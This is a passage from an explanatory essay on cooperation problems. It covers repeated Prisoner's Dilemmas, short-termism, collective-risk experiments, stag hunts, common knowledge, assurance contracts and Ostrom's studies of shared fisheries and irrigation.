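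Permanent cooperation, which pays each player 3, meets that test. So does a lopsided arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round. The exploiter then averages 4 and the exploited player 1.5. The exploited player keeps cooperating because defecting would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of 1. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

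Repetition therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. If δ is high, a player who expects the other to follow the cooperative rule does best to follow it too, and one who expects defection does best to defect. The players still have to settle on the same outcome, and they may disagree about which one it should be.

### Impatience, departures and people not yet born

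People often use "short-termism" for different problems. One is impatience, as with the fishing crews whose loans fall due before the stock can recover. Another is that decision-makers may leave before the costs arrive. A minister may care about the distant future but be judged only on what happens before the next election. Longer terms, or pay that depends on results after someone has left, would address this second problem.

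The last problem is that people who have not been born cannot promise anything in return for restraint today, or punish anyone for failing to show it. Meeting the condition for δ does not help, because even a perfectly patient person who uses up a resource loses nothing when later generations go without it. People who leave something for those generations do so only out of concern for them or because a rule requires it.

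An experiment led by the biologist Manfred Milinski distinguished people's impatience from their reluctance to benefit future generations. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, people cooperated less when the reward for reaching a common goal came a few weeks later instead of at once, and even less when the benefit went to future generations instead of themselves.

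### Executives and quarterly earnings

Much of the evidence on short-termism in business comes from asking executives directly. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, and interviewed 20 more at length. If their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8 per cent said they would change accounting assumptions, which would improve the reported figures without changing the business itself.

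The survey also included a question about whether they would start a specific project. The project offers a return of 16 per cent, the company's cost of capital is 12 per cent and the risk is no greater than usual, so it is worth doing. But stock analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and starting the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
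|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row, but the chance of going ahead with it falls by 21 percentage points when it would make the company miss the forecast instead of just meeting it. In a separate question, 78 per cent of the executives said they would give up some value to smooth earnings from one period to the next.

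These executives were not necessarily impatient. The interviews suggest that investors expect almost any company to be able to find an extra cent or two to meet its target. When a company misses by a cent, investors suspect that something is badly wrong, and the share price falls. An executive who refuses to find the extra cent therefore makes a sound company look troubled. If every company stopped straining to meet its targets, a small miss would reveal little and nobody would need to cut research to avoid one. This is close to Akerlof's rat race, in which workers work too fast because employers cannot observe their ability. Many of the executives disliked issuing earnings forecasts but continued because they saw it as a "necessary evil".

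Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. The stock market may be only part of the explanation. Among the few respondents from private companies, which have no listed shares, the average chance of going ahead fell from 79 to 63 per cent, much like the fall at listed companies. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal later concluded, in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies striving to hit earnings targets had destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds, but a survey of this kind is much better evidence that the practice is common than of its total cost.

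Some economists doubt that markets are short-sighted overall. Investors bid up Amazon's shares during years when it made little or no profit. Steven Kaplan pointed out in 2018 that critics had been accusing American companies of short-termism for decades. If they were right, underinvestment should eventually have reduced profits, but profits had stayed high. This is a good argument against the claim that short-termism is ruining business in general, but companies may still have passed up projects that would have raised profits further. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found in 2015 that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The evidence suggests that investors can be patient when they understand a company's plans, but that quarterly targets still distort some decisions.

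### Voters and disaster preparedness

Politicians face a similar problem when they spend money to prevent disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across the 3,141 US counties. They separated federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

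Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. A president who wanted votes therefore had good reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparing for one.

The two political scientists offer several possible explanations, and most of them do not require impatient voters:

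- Relief often goes to individuals, while preparedness usually protects a whole area.
- News programmes show rescue workers more often than drainage works.
- A flood barrier may prove its worth only after the president who paid for it has left office.
- Even then, voters cannot see the damage that would have happened without it.
- Voters may simply care less about benefits that come later.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) tested whether voters are indifferent to disaster prevention. In national surveys, one of them with 2,932 American adults, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Their support held up when the questions mentioned higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and when they read arguments for putting relief first. Many brought up prevention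 before the survey mentioned it.

Survey respondents can favour prevention without having to pay for it, and the sample was not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They cite an earlier survey in which people divided $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparation. The federal government has spent between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention, depending on the estimate.

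These results can fit with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters can see exactly what they are choosing in a ballot measure, but in a presidential election few know how much the government has spent on their local flood defences. They may value prevention and still fail to reward it, because they do not see who provided it. Politicians also seem to misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published in 2022, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

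The president's incentive is equally weak under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Better information will change little if voters are impatient, but if they cannot see what the government has done, publishing each county's defences and their condition could give politicians a reason to improve them. The evidence on attitudes favours the second explanation, but no one has yet shown that such publicity would change presidential votes.

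### Leaving something for the next group

Future generations cannot vote or reciprocate. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment designed to study this problem without waiting decades. In the "intergenerational goods game", five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another group of five. Otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

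Taking 20 is always best for a selfish player, because restraint benefits only strangers. Even so, 68 per cent of players took 10 or less, their fair share of a sustainable total. But the first group preserved only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, and none lasted to the fourth group.

Many groups can fail even when most players show restraint. If restrained players take exactly 10 each, a single player who takes more pushes the group's total above 50. When 68 per cent of players show restraint, the chance that all five members of a group do so is only about 15 per cent.

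In another version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote was binding on all five. Three restrained players could therefore overrule two greedy ones. At the same rate of restraint as before, a group would have about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least three restrained players. But the rate also rose to 88 per cent, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. At that rate, the chance is nearly 99 per cent. All 20 pools survived through every generation.

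Most of the benefit of voting disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate long sequences of groups. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of pools had survived when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5 per cent had when it bound three.

Voting also worked fairly well when restraint required a larger sacrifice. Lowering the sustainable total from 50 units to 40 reduced the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points, and lowering it to 30 reduced the chance by about as much again. But voting relies on a majority that already cares about later groups, since selfish voters would choose to empty the pool. Real electorates also often face much larger sacrifices than players in a game for small sums, and they may disagree about how much they can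 safely take, whereas everyone in the experiment knew the exact limit.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Cooperation should be easier when a future disaster also threatens the people who have to pay to prevent it. Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a "collective-risk" game. Six players each receive €40, and in each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all risk losing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a later repeat of the game with equal and unequal starting sums.

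An equal share of the target is €20. The table compares what a player can expect when all six pay that share and when nobody pays.

| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | All pay €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the group does better by not paying. At 90 per cent, paying is clearly better. A player who expects the other five to pay exactly their shares then has no incentive to free ride, because paying nothing would make the group miss the target and leave that player with a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40. Yet only half of the ten groups that faced the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

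The temptation in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore does not explain the failures at 90 per cent. Players may wait, hoping that somebody else will pay more than an equal share. Since no one can pay more than €4 in a round, a group that waits too long cannot catch up. Those who have already paid may also become discouraged. A later experiment, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, let players share their mood and expectations. This helped cooperative players to persist after the group had fallen behind, but made no difference to committed free riders.

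### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players do not know the amount. They ran 40 games at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, each with ten students. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed too few, each student lost €15.

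When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others had contributed 135, withholding one expensive chip would have saved a student €1 but lost them €15, so contributing a fair share was an equilibrium. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten succeeded.

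By contrast, when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, including those that also did not know how large the loss would be. Uncertainty about the threshold had turned the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit of the chip. A student who paid €1 for an expensive chip therefore got back €0.20, while the group as a whole got €2.

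The students kept their pledges much more reliably when doing so was also in their own interest. When only the threshold was unknown, they proposed an ambitious average target of 166 chips and pledged 158, but contributed 77. Some 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged.

The same reasoning predicts how precise the warning needs to be. If the possible thresholds span w chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than its €1 cost only if w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but four groups out of ten did when it was 10 chips wide.

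Those games gave the students only one chance to contribute. In real negotiations, countries can see what others have done and respond. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* therefore used a game with ten rounds. The 240 participants, in Australia, played in groups of six and had $40 each. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. Others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240. The groups that knew the exact threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 per cent for the others.

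Contributions fell only from $119 to $101. Most of the difference in safety came from the threshold itself, since a group that paid $120 would still have only an even chance of meeting a threshold that could be as high as $240. In the researchers' model, a group acting entirely in its common interest would have paid about $107, and purely self-interested players about $11, so the groups were much closer to the cooperative figure. Cooperation collapsed under uncertainty in the single-round game, but uncertainty reduced it far less when people could watch one another pay.

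Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance of safety to 61 per cent, although with only ten groups in each condition the increase could be due to chance. These groups could have guaranteed their safety if each person had contributed $2 more than a fair share of the expected threshold, but only two of the ten did. Scientists may not be able to give such precise warnings about the climate. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deep uncertainty makes tipping points a poor trigger for action.

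A larger experiment in 2026 also varied how much groups had to contribute to avoid a loss. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. If a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens. All 25 groups succeeded when they knew they needed 100 tokens, half of their total, but only 64 per cent did when they knew they needed 150, three quarters of it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, 28 per cent of groups reached 150.

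The failures with a known threshold of 150 are more surprising, because everybody knew what to do and would have gained if all had done it. But paying was riskier than at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, a player who commits to a full share at the start gives up 30 tokens and ends with 10 if the others pay their shares too, or 1 if they do not. A player who pays nothing ends with 4. If these are the only two choices, paying is worthwhile only if the chance that the others will all pay is at least one in three. At the lower threshold, a chance of one in nine is enough.

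## When cooperation fails for lack of trust

In the last of those experiments, players who knew that their group needed 150 tokens had no reason to free ride if all the others contributed their shares. They were in an assurance game, in which players hold back because they fear that someone else will.

In the simplest version, two players each get 4 if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, and one who holds back gets 3 whatever the other does.

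| | The other cooperates | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 3 | 3 |

Both players cooperating and both holding back are equilibria, because a player who switches alone does worse, dropping from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. Both players prefer the first outcome, but holding back guarantees a player 3, while cooperating risks getting 0.

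If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 4p on average, which is more than the certain 3 from not cooperating only if p is above 0.75. A player who thinks the other has a 50% chance of cooperating expects 2 from cooperating, and so sensibly takes the 3.

Larger groups need much more trust. Suppose cooperation yields 4 only if all ten members of a group cooperate, and each of the other nine does so independently with probability p. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if p⁹ is above 0.75, so p must be above about 0.97. If each of the nine is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them cooperate is only 39 per cent.

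### Stag and hare

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) argued that the game deserves as much attention as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of his examples comes from David Hume, who thought two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow, because each can see that the project ends if either doesn't do their part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it.

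Since a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can work like a stag hunt, even patient players need some trust. Skyrms used a comparison in which each player either cooperates until the other defects or defects from the start. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.6, the cooperative rule is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to follow it too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a chance of 1 in 17 is enough, because a patient player risks little by cooperating once.

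Suppose people in a population that hunts hare meet at random and copy whatever has been working best. With the payoffs in the table, hunting stag works better only when more than three quarters of the population already does it, so the first few people to try it do worse than everyone else and give up. Random experiments could eventually carry the population past that point. But a population of stag hunters returns to hare once a little over a quarter of them happen to switch, which is far more likely than more than three quarters of hare hunters happening to switch to stag. In the long run, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

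Cooperation is more likely in models where people can choose their partners. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle let simulated hunters return more often to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters ended up hunting mostly with each other, so they earned more than the hare hunters. As long as hunters changed partners faster than they changed what they hunted, the hare hunters gradually copied them. If this model is right, a few people willing to cooperate do better when they can find one another than when they are scattered among strangers.

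### When one person can hold everybody back

The best-known experiment on this problem is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes the setup. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. They could not talk, and after each round they usually learned only the group's lowest effort.

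Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Free riding did not pay, because a student who dropped from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7 saved 10 cents of effort but lost 20 cents of output.

Even so, 72 per cent of the students had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free for some groups, and 84 per cent of students immediately chose 7. When they restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. Working well together for a while had not given them enough confidence to continue.

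Pairs with the same payoffs did much better when the partners stayed together. In those pairs, 90 per cent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend.

Much of the difference arises because larger groups require more trust. A student who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. For 7 to be the better bet, the other student in a pair has to be more than 50 per cent likely to choose it, while in a group of 16 each of the other 15 has to be more than about 95 per cent likely. Partners who stay together can also build trust, since one can choose 7 for a round or two to show the other that it is safe. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six and found that size matters even among small groups.

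This game is unusually harsh, because a single cautious student ruins the result for everybody. In related experiments, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Effort did not collapse in these groups, which usually had nine students, and nearly all of them settled at the median they started with. Large groups can therefore sustain cooperation if the project can survive a few people holding back, but low effort at the start may persist.

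### Knowing that the others know

People can all want to cooperate, and all know this about each other, and still fail. Suppose a messenger privately tells each of Hume's neighbours that the other is willing to dig. Neither knows that the other has heard this, so each worries that the other might still have doubts and stay at home, leaving him to dig alone. If somebody announces in the village square that both are willing, while the two are standing there, the worry disappears because each sees the other listening.

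The announcement creates common knowledge: everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (1998) argued that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, and that many cultural practices help produce it. At a mass ceremony, people see what is happening and see the rest of the crowd watching it too. People sitting in an inward-facing circle can watch each other's faces. Companies use the most popular television programmes, whose viewers know that millions of others are watching, to advertise goods that people like to consume together. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* uses the same idea to explain why public festivals during the French Revolution favoured circular layouts.

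These are interpretations of history, and a ceremony may also move people by its beauty or its message. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* describes a more direct test. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or when each learned them separately.

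Publicity can also destroy trust. After every round of the minimum-effort game, the students learned from a public announcement how little effort the most cautious of them had made.

### Support that people cannot see

People may also hold back because they think too few others agree with them. In 2024 the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. According to IZA's *Broad majority of global population supports climate action*, 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. Our World in Data reports that people guessed, on average, that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the money, and that people guessed too low in every country.

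Someone who would contribute if half the population did would hold back if they guessed that 43 per cent would, but contribute if they learned that the figure was 69 per cent. But people can tell an interviewer that they would pay without having to do it, so the 69 per cent probably overstates how many would, and the lower guesses may be closer to how people would behave. People also tend to underestimate large percentages of any kind.

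Norms in Saudi Arabia required women to get approval from a male guardian, typically a husband or father, before working, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a field experiment with young married men there, including 500 in the main experiment in Riyadh. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the real figure. Those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

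The same approach has done little for the climate. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that they underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted that human activity causes climate change. Telling them the true figure did not make them noticeably more willing to change their lifestyles or support government action. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

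The two cases involve different obstacles. If a husband wants his wife to work and fears only what other men will think, learning that they approve removes the only obstacle. Someone who learns that most people accept climate science still has to pay for a new heating system, and one household's sacrifice still makes almost no difference to the climate. Geiger and colleagues also corrected beliefs about what other people think, which is less reassuring than evidence of what they will do.

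### Systems that nobody can leave alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) applies similar reasoning to institutions. Buyers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and vice versa. Even if every user would be happier on a new site, the first to move would find it empty.

In academic publishing, scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look for those journals on a CV, and the committees look for them because the best work appears there. An editor who made an unusual demand, such as independent replication of every result, would lose good papers to other journals. Each party responds sensibly to the others, so convincing one of them that the system is bad changes very little.

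Yudkowsky finds such cases especially frustrating because the better arrangement would also be stable once people reached it. Sometimes people do reach it, as when the editors of *Lingua*, a linguistics journal owned by Elsevier, resigned together in 2015 and founded a new journal, *Glossa*. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967. A date that everybody knew was enough to coordinate a change that no driver could have made alone.

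Not everyone wants to leave a bad system, however. The owner of an expensive journal profits from it, and members of a licensed profession may like the rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Reassurance won't persuade people who would lose from the change. Yudkowsky discusses such cases alongside the Craigslist example. An outsider may also be wrong about the alternative. If nobody has moved to a supposedly better website, the users may be stuck, or they may have tried it and disliked it.

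### Agreements that start only when enough people sign

A public statement, such as the one employees of AI companies signed in 2026, can show people how many others share their view. A conditional pledge also commits each signer to act if enough others sign, so nobody has to act alone. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, collecting backers' money only if a project reaches its target. Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract.

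In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) used the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The table shows one resident's payoffs under three rules.

| Rule | If the others don't help: help / stay away | If the others help: help / stay away |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree to help | 0 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
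| Work starts only if everyone agrees to help | 0 / 0 | 900 / 0 |

Without an agreement, a resident deciding whether to help build the dike faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. The resident has two reasons to stay away, since helping alone wastes 100 and letting the others do the work gains an extra 50. If work starts only when enough people have agreed to help, the resident no longer risks wasted effort but is still tempted to free ride. Requiring everyone to agree removes that temptation too, because the dike won't be built if anyone stays away.

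That leaves an assurance game, and the town can still fail. A resident who expects somebody to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, and may not bother to go to the town hall. If enough people stay away for this reason, the agreement fails as they expected.

Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the project fails. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes a simple case: a public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Suppose an organiser asks each of them to pay $80 if all ten sign. If fewer sign, nobody pays, and the organiser gives each person who signed a $5 bonus.

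| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so no one's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. All ten sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. The organiser could charge just under $100 each and keep nearly $200, although Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to bring the price down.

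Requiring all ten signatures lets one person who dislikes the project block it. Suppose instead that nine signatures are enough and each signer pays $89. Someone who signs gains $11 if the project succeeds, but a tenth person who stays out gains $100. Signing is then no longer the best choice in every case, but anyone who expects the project to fail still has a reason to sign, because signers receive the bonus if it does. In Tabarrok's model exactly nine people sign, although each would rather be the one who stays out, and the contract doesn't determine who that is.

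An organiser also rarely knows how much the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok considered a case where its value to different people is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, a profit-maximising organiser with a large group asks for so much money that the project goes ahead only about half the time.

In laboratory tests, bonuses helped but did not guarantee success. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, had groups of ten students try to fund projects in two-minute campaigns. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth about 600 to the group on average. When students only got their pledges back if a project failed, 43.5 per cent of projects reached their target. When they were also promised a bonus of 20 per cent of their pledge if the project failed, the share rose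 to 60.5 per cent. With the bonus limited to pledges made in the first minute, the share was 67 per cent, but the difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance.

Unsuccessful campaigns also came closer to their targets when every pledge earned a bonus, falling 29 dollars short on average instead of 86. The larger shortfall without bonuses suggests that students had given up on those campaigns. With bonuses, many students were waiting until the last seconds to see whether others would pay.

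A later experiment applied the idea to a buyer who needs several owners to sell, where each owner can earn more by holding out. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without it.

All these contracts depend on someone who can make people pay what they pledged. That was easy in the laboratory, because students could not withdraw a pledge. The organiser also has to risk some money on the bonuses and know in advance what to build.

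### Telling the two problems apart

The most useful test for telling an assurance game from a Prisoner's Dilemma is whether people would cooperate if they were certain that everyone else would. They would in an assurance game, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Drivers keep to the correct side of an empty road at night even without police, because they gain nothing by crossing over and might meet someone coming the other way. Many of them still break the speed limit, even if they are glad when other people keep to it.

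This is why a pledge can be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the assurance game, a believable promise raises p above 0.75, which makes keeping the promise in each player's interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes the promise learns only that defecting will now earn 5 instead of 1. Barrett and Dannenberg's student participants kept their pledges in the first kind of game and mostly broke them in the second.

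Asking people which game they are in is less useful, because players in an assurance game and players who intend to defect would both say "I would stop if the others did." The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises can be uninformative even in some assurance games. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a deer together, while a hunter who chases hares earns 3 if the other does the same and 3.5 if the other is away waiting for a deer. Both still do best by hunting the deer together, but a nervous hunter who has already decided to chase hares has a reason to promise to hunt the deer, since he earns more if the other believes him.

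Better evidence comes from watching what people do when others are already cooperating and they could cheat without being caught. If they cooperate anyway, a public count of supporters or a conditional pledge may be all the group needs. If they cheat, the pledge has to come with changes to the payoffs, such as inspections and fines, or a deposit that cheaters lose.

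## How communities govern shared resources: Ostrom's findings

Inspections and fines can make cooperation worthwhile, but someone has to carry them out, and an inspector who makes mistakes may do more harm than good. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used a small version of Hardin's pasture to compare an outside authority with an agreement among the herders themselves. Most of the book is about how real fishing crews, farmers and villagers have dealt with the same problem.

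### An inspector who makes mistakes

In the book's first chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, two herders share a meadow. Each can graze half the animals the meadow can feed, or as many as they can sell at a profit. Each earns 10 if both keep to half, and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because overgrazing earns a herder 1 more whatever the other does.

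Now suppose an outside authority fines anyone it believes has overgrazed 2.

| Rule | If the other holds back: hold back / overgraze | If the other overgrazes: hold back / overgraze |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 10 / 11 | −1 / 0 |
| Fine of 2, always correct | 10 / 9 | −1 / −2 |
| Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time | 9.4 / 9.6 | −1.6 / −1.4 |

An authority that never errs prevents overgrazing. One that judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time fines 30 per cent of the herders who held back and fails to fine 30 per cent of those who overgrazed. Overgrazing is then still the better choice, so both herders overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than if there were no authority.

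If the fine is 2 and the authority is right with probability q, a herder who overgrazes expects to pay 2q in fines and one who holds back expects to pay 2(1 − q). The difference must exceed the 1 gained by overgrazing, so q must be above 0.75. A bigger fine can partly make up for poor judgement. At 70 per cent accuracy, any fine above 2.5 is enough to deter overgrazing, but with a fine of 3, herders who hold back would wrongly be fined 0.9 each on average. If the authority is right only half the time, no fine is large enough.

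Alternatively, the two herders can make a contract before bringing their animals to the meadow, limiting how many each may graze and splitting the cost of hiring an enforcer. The contract takes effect only if both agree, so neither has to accept less than they would get on an open pasture. If the enforcer charges 4, each herder earns 8. Ostrom thought herders would usually write better rules than distant officials, because they see the grass and each other's animals every day and have a reason to report anyone who cheats.

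The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because the hired enforcer in this game never makes a mistake. An enforcer who charged the same fine but was right only 70 per cent of the time would leave the herders in the same trap. The argument for self-government therefore depends on whether users know more than outsiders and can use that knowledge to catch cheats, which we can only learn by looking at actual communities.

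### Taking turns at Alanya

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers competed for the best spots in the inshore waters off Alanya, Turkey. The competition raised their costs and sometimes led to violence. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years working out a remedy, which the researcher Fikret Berkes later described.

Every September they listed all licensed fishers, including those outside the cooperative, and all usable fishing sites. The sites were far enough apart that a net at one didn't block the fish from reaching the next. The fishers then drew lots for their starting places. From September to January, each boat moved one site east every day, and from January to May, one site west. The fish migrated through the area in one direction and later returned, so reversing the boats' direction gave everyone a similar chance of catching them.

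Enforcing these rules took almost no effort. A crew assigned to a good site would arrive early in the morning, so anyone who tried to take the site would meet the people with the most to lose. The other crews would support them because they wanted the same protection when their own turn came. Fishers settled the few disputes at the local coffeehouse. They left a signed list of the sites with the mayor and the local police, but no official had to patrol the water.

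A government office would have had difficulty designing this system, because working out which sites interfere with one another takes years of fishing there. But the rotation did not limit how many people could fish, and the fishers had no regular meeting where they could change the rules, so Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile.

### Valencia's canals and its Thursday court

Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared water since the Middle Ages. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who used two of the local canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, and what fines offenders would pay. Some of the customs were already centuries old.

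Rain is scarce there, and more than 80 per cent of the farms are smaller than a hectare. When water is low, which is most of the time, farms along each canal receive it in a fixed order. When their turn comes, farmers open a gate and take as much as their crops need, provided they waste none. Anyone who isn't ready waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most need go first, and officials gradually take over deciding how long each gate stays open.

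The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who employs guards and must farm land on that canal. Every Thursday, the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral. No lawyers take part. The presiding officer questions those involved, and the court decides the case immediately in front of a crowd. The syndic of the canal in question stays out of the decision.

Surviving records from Castellón, a similar irrigation system, show 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. About 1,000 households each had around 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or about 25,000 chances in all. Ostrom compared these with about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. If the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would still have been only about 3 per cent. These figures are rough, and nobody can know how much theft went unseen.

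The fines were a few pennies at most, even though stolen water could sometimes save a season's crop, so the farmers must have had other reasons to obey.

### How Mawelle ended up with too many nets

Mawelle is a fishing village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka. Many of its fishers use beach seines, nets half a mile long that take at least eight people to haul in. The beach has room for only two nets at a time, so 20 to 30 would have been enough to make full use of it. By 1971 the villagers owned about 100, and the average net was used only seven times that year. A net cost about three times what a typical household earned in a year and lasted about five years.

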